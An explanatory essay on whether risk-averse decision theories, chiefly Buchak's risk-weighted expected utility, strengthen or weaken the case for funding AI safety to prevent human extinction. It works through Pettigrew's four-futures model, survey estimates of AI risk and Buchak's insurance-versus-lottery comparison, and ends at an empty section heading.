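# Whether risk-averse decision theories favor reducing the risk of human extinction from AI

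## Expected value, risk-weighting and the case for preventing extinction

Advanced artificial intelligence might one day cause human extinction, and AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to make this and lesser AI disasters less likely. How much money the field deserves depends partly on how large the danger is and how far money can reduce it. It also depends on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. But many people prefer a safe option to a gamble that is slightly better on average, which economists call risk aversion.

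Over the past few years, philosophers have worked out how risk aversion affects the case for preventing extinction. Risk aversion sometimes favors prevention, but its effect depends heavily on what the person choosing is cautious about, and on some assumptions it can weaken the case or even reverse it.

### The standard case

The usual argument for preventing extinction starts from totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, counting everyone equally no matter when they live. It assumes that the future could hold an enormous number of good lives if humanity survives, and that funding some projects would lower the probability of extinction, if only by a tiny amount. It also assumes that we should maximize expected value. Multiplying a tiny change in probability by an enormous value still gives a very large expected value, usually much larger than the same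 money could achieve by helping people alive now.

The philosopher Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, puts numbers on this. Imagine a long happy future in which humanity lasts a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time. That makes 10¹⁹ years of very good human life. Pettigrew gives this future only one chance in 100,000, so the sum doesn't lean on optimism. Now suppose a large donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probability it frees up goes to the other possible futures in proportion to how likely they already were. The long happy future then becomes more likely by about one in ten billion. Multiply that by 10¹⁹ and the donation is worth about a billion years of excellent life in expectation. If the same money could save 100 small children from a fatal illness for certain,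 it would add about 7,000 years. (The model also contains a long miserable future, which takes back only about 1% of the gain here, but with which Pettigrew later argues that a risk-averse totalist should want extinction sooner.)

A similar argument works without counting future generations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives it as part of the reason for a decision to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the people now alive. Totalism also counts everyone who would live in later generations.

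The step at issue for risk-averse theories is the last one, the rule that we should maximize the expected total. Totalism ranks outcomes, but it doesn't settle how to choose between acts that might each lead to several outcomes. Pettigrew argues that a totalist can accept every other step and still reject this rule. On this view, totalism supplies the ends of action and decision theory the means, and accepting totalism doesn't commit someone to a particular decision theory.

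Even people with no aversion to risk can reject the conclusion that preventing extinction should come first. Alexandrie and Eden make this case in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), a working paper that became a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They give future generations equal weight, but argue that the case for putting extinction first assumes world population would at least partly recover after a catastrophe that left survivors. In some standard population models it doesn't, so preventing smaller disasters also has lasting benefits, and some other ways of spending the money are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

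### Current estimates of the risk from AI

A project can't reduce the probability of extinction by more than the probability itself, so the standard case for preventing extinction depends on the risk being more than negligible. Published estimates of the risk range from roughly zero to roughly one. Much of the spread comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked about.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods mostly concerns the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted. All had published at one of six leading venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*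 (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Other versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, produced medians of 5% or 10%.

People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts checked for this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. The more serious limitation now is that the answers date from the autumn of 2023. The wording also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which a totalist might value very differently, because a world in which humans have lost control may still contain a great deal of welfare or suffering.

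*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey, conducted more than two years later, that put an adapted version of the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. Most of the gap probably reflects the audience and the wording, though AI had also advanced a good deal in between. People who attend an event about existential risk from AI are not a random sample, and the adapted question added a qualification about AI development going "unimpeded".

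Recent forecasting projects mostly cover outcomes less extreme than extinction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In forecasts made between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Any reasonably quick extinction would also count as such a catastrophe, so the same experts ought to give extinction a lower probability, perhaps a much lower one.

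The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems instead of people as forecasters. Those involved in the project include Philip Tetlock, known for research on the accuracy of expert predictions. The economist and columnist Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates for human extinction or near-extinction rather than a billion deaths. As of March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of such an outcome by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

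Individual researchers' estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Sources can also differ on the same person's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at about 50%. In a recent BBC interview cited by Harford, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

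Many of these people name no time limit, and "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or something vaguer. Their backgrounds also differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts with strong machine-learning skills had little familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, though it doesn't show which side is right. Excluding the Harvard audience and the famous individuals, typical answers for this century or longer lie between about 2% and 16%, though most of the events in question include more than extinction. These are rough guesses, but they are far above the levels at which the standard case would fail because there was too little risk to reduce.

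### Weighting probabilities

To see what risk aversion changes, it helps to write the standard rule down exactly. Suppose an act could lead to outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is. (For a totalist it is total welfare.) The outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The expected utility of the act is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The philosopher Lara Buchak, who developed the best-known risk-averse alternative, illustrates the formula with a trip to the beach. The trip has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probability of cold weather is 0.2, and warm and hot weather each have probability 0.4. The trip's expected utility is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

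The same expected value can be calculated another way. The trip is worth at least 2 whatever the weather. There is a 0.8 chance that the weather will be warm or hot, which adds at least 1, and a 0.4 chance that it will be hot, which adds a further 3. The expected value is therefore 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, which is again 4. This method starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the probability of getting it.

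Buchak's proposal is that each rung needn't count in exact proportion. A cautious person might care a lot about the 2 units that are certain, and rather less about improvements that arrive only if things go well. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), therefore passes each of those chances through a risk function r before using it. With the outcomes in order from worst to best,

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of at least uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

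The risk function r maps each probability to a number between 0 and 1. It never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, REU is the same as expected utility. The standard risk-averse example is r(x) = x^k with k above 1, which reduces every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and reduces smaller probabilities by a larger proportion.

Take r(x) = x². The 0.8 chance of the first improvement now gets a weight of 0.64, and the 0.4 chance of the second gets 0.16. The trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12, compared with 4 before. The same sum also gives the weight that each kind of weather ends up with:

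| Weather | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this utility | Weight when r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 |
| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Cold weather still has a probability of 0.2, and the person choosing knows this, but it gets a weight of 0.36 because it is the worst possible outcome. Hot weather gets much less weight than before. Whether an outcome gains or loses weight depends on its rank, which matters for extinction because people disagree about where extinction ranks among possible futures.

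Risk-weighting also makes the starting level of a risk matter. For someone who maximizes expected utility, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth the same whether the chance was initially 50% or 2%, provided the outcomes at stake are the same. Under REU, those two reductions generally have different values because r is a curve and they fall on different parts of it.

Pettigrew defends risk-averse choices as reasonable with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. Each new species she sees gives her the same amount of pleasure, however many she has already seen, and pleasure is all she cares about. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has an expected utility of 50, against 49 for the first, so an expected-utility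 maximizer must choose it. Yet it seems sensible for Sheila to choose the certain 49 and avoid the risk of seeing none.

REU allows her to prefer 49 birds for certain to a coin flip for 100. The sure thing is worth 49 whatever her risk function, and the gamble is worth 100 × r(½), so she should prefer the sure thing whenever r(½) is below 0.49. With r(x) = x^k, this means (½)^k < 0.49, or k greater than about 1.03, so a very slightly convex risk function is enough. Larger values of k discount unlikely gains steeply. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate, the coin flip is worth about 35 birds for certain, and a 10% chance of 100 birds is worth only about 3. At k = 2, that 10% chance is worth one bird.

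The bird example isn't decisive. Readers have to assume that the hundredth bird adds as much value as the first, but their intuitions come from ordinary life, where the hundredth of almost anything adds less. Someone who prefers the 49 birds may not have fully accepted the assumption. Pettigrew's second piece of evidence avoids this problem. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described four options and showed that many people prefer the first to the second and the fourth to the third, although no assignment of utilities makes expected utility agree with both preferences. If those preferences are rational, expected utility is the wrong rule for rational choice, but its defenders can reply that the preferences are irrational.

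### Two sources of risk aversion, and two objects

The doubt about Sheila suggests an older explanation of caution. A person is risk-averse about a good if, among gambles with the same average amount of it, she prefers those whose possible amounts are closer together. She can have this preference without any risk function, because each extra unit of the good is worth less to her than the last. Her utility function is then concave, meaning that it flattens out as the amount grows. If the value of a day's birdwatching were the square root of the number of species seen, the sure thing would be worth 7 and the gamble 5, so plain expected utility theory would favor the sure thing.

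The same cautious choice can come from a concave utility function, a convex risk function (one that curves upward, as x² does), or both. Concave utility is a claim about how much outcomes are worth, and it fits poorly with a totalism on which each additional good life adds as much value as the one before. A convex risk function doesn't change the value of any outcome, only how much the chances of reaching it count.

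A person can be averse to risk about how good the world turns out to be, whoever causes it (outcome risk aversion), or about how much better her own act makes the world than doing nothing would (difference-making risk aversion). The distinction doesn't affect the choices of someone who maximizes expected utility. The expected difference an act makes equals the expected value of the world with the act minus its expected value without it, so both measures rank the options in the same order. This equality fails under risk aversion, so the two measures can then rank options differently.

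Earthquake kits for a town near a fault line help only when the town is in trouble, so they work like insurance for a donor who wants to make the town's prospects less risky. They are a poor choice for a donor who wants to be confident of having achieved something, because there will probably be no earthquake and the kits will go unused. A donation to AI safety will also very probably make no difference to whether humanity survives. Whether it works like insurance depends on how bad extinction is compared with the other ways the future could go.

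## Aversion to bad outcomes when extinction is the worst of them

Insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average. People buy it anyway, because the money comes when things have gone badly, and a risk-averse person gives extra weight to that case. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen to the world, preventing it seems to deserve extra weight for the same reason.

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use this argument in *The case for strong longtermism* to defend their view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They say that replacing expected welfare with a risk-averse rule seems to strengthen this view, because the projects they recommend make catastrophes less likely. For someone who uses REU, this is right if extinction is fairly unlikely and every future without it is about equally good, but it can be wrong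 if either condition fails.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Suppose there are only two possible futures. Humanity goes extinct with probability q, and we give that outcome a value of 0. Otherwise humanity survives, and the future has value V. Under REU, the world as it stands is worth

REU = r(1 − q) × V

A project that lowers the probability of extinction by a small amount d raises the chance of survival from 1 − q to 1 − q + d. REU then goes up by [r(1 − q + d) − r(1 − q)] × V. When d is small, this is very close to r′(1 − q) × d × V, where r′ is the slope of the risk function. An expected-utility maximizer values the same project at d × V, so the slope tells us how much risk aversion multiplies the standard case. For r(x) = x^k,

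multiplier = k(1 − q)^(k − 1)

With k = 2 and a 10% chance of extinction, the multiplier is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the project is worth 80% more to the risk-averse person. Typical estimates of the risk from AI range from about 2% to 16%. As the risk rises across that range, the multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.68 for k = 2, and from 1.48 to 1.37 for k = 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate.

Suppose the same money could instead buy a benefit b that arrives in every possible future, such as saving some children's lives now. This raises every outcome by b and leaves the gaps between outcomes unchanged, so REU rises by b whatever the risk function. REU therefore favors the extinction project if multiplier × d × V is greater than b, whereas expected utility theory favors it if d × V is greater than b.

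The insurance argument is therefore correct in this simple model, but the bonus is small because the multiplier can't be larger than k, however unlikely extinction is. In the standard case, the extinction project often beats the alternative by a factor of thousands or more, so another factor of 1.5 or 2 hardly matters. It would matter to someone who thought the two projects were close in value.

### When extinction is likely

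The multiplier shrinks as extinction becomes more likely. With k = 2, it falls to 1 when the probability of extinction is 50% and to 0.8 at 60%. With k = 1.5, it reaches 1 at about 56%. For someone who agrees with Roman Yampolskiy that the probability is 99.9%, the multiplier with k = 2 is 0.002, so risk aversion makes a small reduction in the risk 500 times less valuable.

If extinction is likely, survival is the lucky outcome, and risk-averse people give less weight to small increases in the chance of a lucky outcome. They would rather have the benefit b, which still does some good if humanity later dies out. This is surprising, since we would expect a cautious person to care more about a bigger danger.

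*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on risk-weighting. In its model of people who care about their descendants, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they value long-term investments less, including investments in preventing extinction. The argument concerns how much societies will spend rather than how much a totalist should.

Under REU, the effect applies only to cuts that leave most of the danger in place. If k = 2 and the chance of extinction is again 60%, removing the danger completely would raise REU from 0.16V to V, a gain of 0.84V, compared with a gain of 0.6V in expected value. In this example, any cut of more than 20 percentage points is worth more to the risk-averse person than to the risk-neutral one. Risk aversion might therefore give a pessimistic government that could remove most of the risk a stronger reason to act,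 though it would weaken that reason for an equally pessimistic private donor who could remove only a little.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on the alternative to reducing extinction risk. Some benefits, such as faster economic growth in the next century, arrive only if humanity survives. Such a benefit adds r(1 − q) × b to REU, so risk aversion discounts it as well. With r(x) = x^k, the value of a small cut in extinction risk relative to such a benefit rises by a factor of exactly k, however likely extinction is. A high probability of extinction can make risk aversion count against extinction prevention only when the alternative does some good even in the event of extinction. Many health programs do, because they help people within a few years.

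### Health programs, insurance and lottery tickets

The most careful treatment of this choice is *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* (Buchak 2023), by the inventor of REU. It compares three kinds of program. A steady increase program, such as giving malaria nets or cash to poor people, is almost certain to do a small amount of good. Existential insurance lowers the probability of an unlikely and massively bad event, as campaigns against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions try to do. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of something unlikely and massively good, such as settling Mars.

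To isolate the effect of risk attitudes, she gives all three options the same expected utility. The bad event has utility −100, the neutral outcome 0, and the good event 100. The insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the neutral outcome, and the lottery ticket moves one percentage point from the neutral outcome to the good event. The health program leaves the probabilities alone and makes the neutral outcome slightly better. Each option adds 1 to expected utility, so an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent among them.

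A risk-averse person prefers the insurance to the health program, and the health program to the lottery ticket. Buchak leaves the probabilities of the good and bad events open. If both are 10% and r(x) = x², the insurance raises the chance of avoiding the bad event from 0.90 to 0.91, and the weight on avoiding it from 0.81 to 0.8281. Multiplying that increase in weight by 100 gives a gain of 1.81. The lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event from 0.10 to 0.11, and its weight from 0.01 to 0.0121, for a gain of 0.21. The health program's gain is 1.00.

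The ranking doesn't depend on these numbers, or even on REU. It holds for anyone who dislikes spreading the possible outcomes further apart around the same average, because such a person would rather add a unit of expected utility to the worst outcome than to a better one. People who enjoy risk rank the options in the opposite order, with the lottery ticket first and the insurance last.

The health program does not come first in either case. Buchak calls this surprising, because many people would say they prefer malaria nets because they don't like to gamble. If the programs are equally good on average, disliking risk in how the world turns out is no reason to choose the one that is sure to help. Disliking unknown probabilities or wanting to be sure of having made a difference oneself could be a reason.

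Her result comes with several conditions:

- The programs must have the same expected utility. If they don't, risk aversion still pushes in the same direction, but it may not push hard enough to change the choice.
- The values must be finite. If extinction were infinitely bad, any cut in its probability would beat any health program and the risk function would be irrelevant.
- The bad event must really be much worse than the other outcomes, even though those include a great deal of poverty and early death. This depends on how we add up welfare across people, though a totalist who expects a good future can easily accept it for extinction.

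The health program in the example helps only in the neutral outcome. In a footnote, Buchak considers a program that adds 1 to every outcome, including the bad one, and says that a person with very extreme risk aversion could prefer it to the insurance. The insurance makes the bad event less likely but usually can't rule it out, and someone who cares only about the worst case will want to improve the worst case. The risk aversion has to be very extreme only if the bad event is unlikely. At a probability of 10%, k has to be above about 37, but at 60%, k = 2 is enough, for the reason given above. The definition of existential insurance excludes the 60% case by requiring the bad event to have a small probability. People who think AI will probably kill everyone therefore can't use the result without checking which kind of health program they have in mind.

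Buchak first gave the argument in a 2019 lecture at Oxford, and the Global Priorities Institute (2019) has published a transcript. In the lecture she states the practical conclusion more strongly, saying that a health program has to be "a lot better" than the insurance to justify funding it instead. In the worked example, the program would need about 81% more expected utility. That margin is large for an ordinary investment decision, but much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of what AI safety work achieves.

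### When the world is already risky

The same article warns against treating donations as if they were the only gamble. Suppose a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 will do either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on whether that charity's methods work. If nothing else about the world were uncertain, a risk-averse donor would generally split the money to avoid staking it all on one method, while an expected-utility maximizer would see no advantage in splitting.

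But Buchak describes how uncertainty about the rest of the world can change the risk-averse donor's choice. If one of the charities protects against a danger that may already exist, such as a disease that may be present in the population, the donor should give it the whole $200, because that reduces the overall risk more than splitting would. If other people have already given much more to one charity, she should give everything to the other, because the goal is to balance the world's total giving.

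Background uncertainty can also make risk aversion irrelevant. If the total value of the world is already uncertain enough, with a large enough chance of extreme values, the option with the higher expected utility may stochastically dominate the other. It then has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. REU never favors a dominated option, so the risk-averse donor must agree with the expected-utility maximizer. Buchak takes this point from Christian Tarsney, whose *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice.

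It is hard to tell how far this applies to AI safety. A totalist does face a wide range of possible outcomes, from extinction to civilizations that last for billions of years. But the general result Buchak cites shows only that, for any two options with different expected utilities, some background uncertainty would make the better one dominate. Our world may not provide that background for a particular pair of charities. She adds that the background matters most for an individual, whose gift is tiny compared with everything else that is uncertain. A large group of donors who choose together may move enough money to outweigh the background uncertainty, and then their attitude to risk matters again.

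### Very good futures that are unlikely

The simple model gave survival a single value, V. But as Greaves and MacAskill point out, the standard case gets most of its expected value from futures that are extremely good and quite unlikely. When possible population sizes differ by many orders of magnitude, the largest one we give any chance at all tends to determine the average.

Pettigrew's model shows how REU weights such a future. Without the long miserable future, extinction is the worst outcome in the model. Extinction within a century is worth 10⁴ years of excellent life and has a probability of 1%. A middling future is worth 10¹¹ such years and has nearly all the remaining probability. The long happy future still has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the donation is the same as before.

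The donation now raises both the chance of getting at least the middling future, which is already about 99%, and the tiny chance of getting the long happy one. The value of each increase is multiplied by the slope of the risk function at the relevant probability. With k = 1.5, the slope is about 1.5 for the middling future and 1.5 × √0.00001, or about 0.0047, for the long happy one, so the part of the donation's value that comes from the long happy future falls about 210-fold.

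| Gain from the donation, in years of excellent life | Expected utility | REU, k = 1.5 | REU, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a better chance of at least the middling future | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| From a better chance of the long happy future | 1,010 million | 4.8 million | 0.02 million |
| Total | 1,011 million | 6.3 million | 2 million |

In Buchak's terms, the donation is both insurance and a lottery ticket. Risk aversion makes the insurance more valuable, which is consistent with Greaves and MacAskill's argument. But nearly all of the expected value came from the lottery ticket, and at k = 1.5 the donation loses more than 99% of its value. This version of the model includes no outcome worse than extinction, so aversion to such outcomes can't explain the loss.

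The donation is still worth far more than saving 100 children, which adds about 7,000 years. Suppose instead that it were 10,000 times less effective, lowering the probability of extinction by only one in a billion. An expected-utility maximizer would value it at about 101,000 years and still prefer it to saving the children. At k = 1.5, the donation is worth about 630 years, so the risk-averse totalist should save the children.

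Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, discuss people who prefer poverty relief to reducing existential risks, even when reducing the risks has more expected value, and who explain this by saying they are risk-averse. They argue that the explanation makes sense only if these people are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, rather than in the total value of the world. That is right when preventing extinction is purely insurance, but this example shows that it isn't right in general, because an ordinary aversion to risk in total value is enough to reverse the choice.

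How much the case weakens depends on the probability of the very good future, not on its value. *Exceeding Expectations* discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a future with 10⁵² happy lives has a 1% chance. Greaves and MacAskill consider a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way. They say their "low" estimate of the size of the future could correspond to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system.

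| Very good future | Probability | Fall in its contribution, k = 1.5 | Fall in its contribution, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵² happy lives, in *Exceeding Expectations* | 1 in 100 | 7-fold | 50-fold |
| Settling the Milky Way, in Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 10,000 | 67-fold | 5,000-fold |
| Long happy future, in Pettigrew | 1 in 100,000 | 210-fold | 50,000-fold |
| Settling the solar system, in Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in a billion | 21,000-fold | 500-million-fold |

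Risk aversion therefore does little to weaken the case for reducing extinction risk if you think a vast and happy future is fairly likely once we avoid extinction, but it could weaken the case a lot if you think such a future is very unlikely and rely on it because it would be so enormous.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI safety would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by at least 0.001 percentage points. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates, so the figure is a judgment. On their low estimate of the size of the future, each $100 then does as much good as saving a million lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets. If all of that million comes from the one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, it falls to about 47 lives at k = 1.5. At k =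 2 it falls to 0.002 lives, fewer than the same money would save through malaria nets.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" also gives a "restricted" estimate, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds, with 10¹⁴ people living on Earth over about the next million years. On this estimate, $100 of AI safety spending is worth only 100 lives. But if survival would very probably bring a future of about that size, the spending works almost entirely as insurance against extinction, and risk aversion raises its value to about 150 lives at k = 1.5 and 200 at k = 2. A risk-averse totalist who wants to defend AI safety would therefore do better to appeal to the next million years on Earth than to settling the galaxy.

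## Futures worse than extinction and Pettigrew's argument

A totalist has to accept that some futures would be worse than extinction, which was the worst outcome in every example so far. If a life can contain so much suffering that it is worse than no life at all, a long future full of such lives has a negative total, and extinction is better. Preventing extinction makes long futures more likely, including miserable ones. Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse totalist should therefore want extinction to become more likely.

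Pettigrew offers this argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be among our highest priorities, and not as advice. He ends the 2022 working paper by hoping that readers won't change where they give because of it. In the 2024 version, published in *The Monist*, he stays agnostic about what we should conclude. He thinks the argument's conclusion must be wrong but can't find the faulty step.

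### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one the correct decision theory recommends, once you give it some attitudes of your own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. In moral decisions you should use your own probabilities and your own risk function, as long as they are reasonable, but your utilities must measure what is morally good.
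4. Given what we know at present, a moderately risk-averse person who follows these rules gets a higher REU by making extinction more likely than by doing nothing or by preventing it.

Premise 3 carries a person's caution over from private decisions into moral ones. Sheila's choice between nature reserves is weak support for that, because the only pleasure at stake is her own. In the *Monist* version she is a donor instead, who can bring about 49 extra happy lives for certain or take a coin flip for 100. If choosing the 49 still seems reasonable, caution is at least permissible when the welfare belongs to other people. (Pettigrew has a separate argument, from the risk attitudes of the people affected, that would extend the conclusion to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves.)

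Someone could accept REU and still doubt that we should apply it to one gamble at a time. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, describes a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's well-being by 1 unit or raise it by 2. With r(x) = x², treating one patient is worth −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25, so a risk-averse doctor should refuse. But with 100 patients and independent results, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%, so even a moderately risk-averse doctor should go ahead. Stefánsson concludes that planners who take the long view and consider many future gambles together should accept more risk.

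This is a good reason not to be too cautious about ordinary policies, but a much weaker one when it comes to preventing extinction. Good and bad results average out only when the gambles are largely independent. Humanity has only one long-run future, so everyone who donates to prevent extinction is gambling on the same outcome.

### Four possible futures

Only premise 4 requires numbers. The model has four futures, and one unit of utility is a year of excellent human life.

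| Future | What happens | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Humanity lasts a billion years, with 10 billion people at a time, nearly all living extraordinarily good lives | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | A happy future that is much shorter, or a long one that is mediocre | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, and life is mediocre until then | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
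| Long miserable | Humanity lasts a billion years, with 10 billion people at a time, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The figure for the long miserable future assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Pettigrew also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one. He says longtermists often assume something like this because average well-being has risen so much over the past thousand years.

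A donor can do nothing, lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount. This change is "one in ten thousand" in the paper's text but 1 in 100,000 in its formulas. As in the earlier examples, the probability taken from extinction is divided among the other futures in proportion to how likely they already were, so lowering extinction risk raises the probability of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion.

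An expected-utility maximizer would rank prevention first, doing nothing second and making extinction more likely last. Prevention still raises expected utility by about a billion units, because the long miserable future reduces the benefit by only about 1%. Making extinction more likely lowers expected utility by about a billion units.

REU starts from the worst outcome, which is now the long miserable future. If p is the probability of the long happy future and s the probability of the long miserable one, then to a very good approximation

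REU = −10¹⁹ + r(1 − s) × 10¹⁹ + r(0.99) × 10¹¹ + r(p) × 10¹⁹

The chance of avoiding the long miserable future, 1 − s, is almost 1, so the slope of the risk function there is about k. At k = 1.5, a small fall in that chance gets 1.5 times the weight it has in expected utility, while a better chance of the long happy future still gets very little weight. The table shows how much prevention adds or takes away, in millions of units.

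| Effect of preventing extinction | Expected utility | REU, k = 1.4 | REU, k = 1.5 | REU, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance of the long happy future | +1,010 | +14.1 | +4.8 | +0.02 |
| Better chance of at least the middling future | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Worse chance of the long miserable future | −10.1 | −14.1 | −15.2 | −20.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | +1.4 | −8.9 | −18.2 |

At k = 1.5, prevention lowers REU by about 8.9 million units, and making extinction more likely raises it by the same amount. REU therefore ranks the three options in the reverse of their expected-utility order. Even for a donor who refuses on principle to make extinction more likely, doing nothing has higher REU than prevention, and saving 100 children has higher REU than doing nothing.

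### Where the order flips

Pettigrew doesn't work out how much risk aversion the reversal needs, but it follows from the formula in a few steps. Preventing extinction raises p and s by the same small proportion, which we can call g. The long happy future has a weight of p^k, and raising p by the proportion g raises that weight by about k × g × p^k. Meanwhile the chance of avoiding the long miserable future falls by g × s, and since the slope there is about k, its weight falls by about k × g × s. The two futures are equally far from zero, so if we ignore the middling future for a moment, prevention is better when

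k × g × p^k > k × g × s, or simply p^k > s

Taking logarithms of both sides (and remembering that the logarithm of a probability is negative) gives

k < ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 10⁻⁷ and p = 10⁻⁵, the tipping point is 7/5, or 1.4. Including the middling future moves it to about 1.41.

That is only mild risk aversion. Someone with k = 1.4 values a coin flip for 100 new bird species about as much as 38 species for certain. Stefánsson, following Buchak, uses k = 2 as the standard example of a risk-averse person, which is well past the tipping point. If we accept the model's probabilities, we can't dismiss the result as one that only very timid people would reach.

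But the tipping point depends heavily on those probabilities. Suppose both long futures become more likely, but the happy one stays 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

| Probability of the long happy future | Probability of the long miserable future | Value of k at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
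| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 3 in 10 | 3 in 1,000 | 4.8 |

In the last row, the long miserable future is 30,000 times as likely as in Pettigrew's model, yet it takes far more risk aversion to make extinction look attractive. At k = 4.8, a person would value a 50% chance of 100 birds at less than 4 birds for certain, and would take 61 birds for certain over a 90% chance of 100. Few people are that cautious about anything when they value each additional unit as much as the last.

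When k is a whole number, x^k is the chance that a good result with probability x comes up k times in a row. Someone with k = 2 in effect plays each gamble twice and counts only the worse result. If the long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of getting it both times is 1 in ten billion, so it gets almost no weight. If its probability is 30%, the chance of getting it both times is 9%, so it is still worth a great deal.

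The result therefore depends on the long happy future being very improbable, and the paper gives little support for that. Pettigrew defends the 100-to-1 odds by pointing to historical progress. His only argument for the low probability is that the middling future can come about in so many ways that it must be by far the most likely. Other philosophers have been more hopeful about the future, though not in a way that gives a probability. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Derek Parfit, in a brief and inconclusive discussion, leaned towards thinking that the good in human history as a whole will outweigh the bad.

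The tipping point also depends on the odds. If the long happy future has a 30% chance and the long miserable one has a 3% chance, so the odds are only 10 to 1, the tipping point falls to about 3. A risk-averse totalist who wants to defend preventing extinction needs to think that a very good future is reasonably likely and that a terrible one is much less likely.

### Pettigrew's robustness checks

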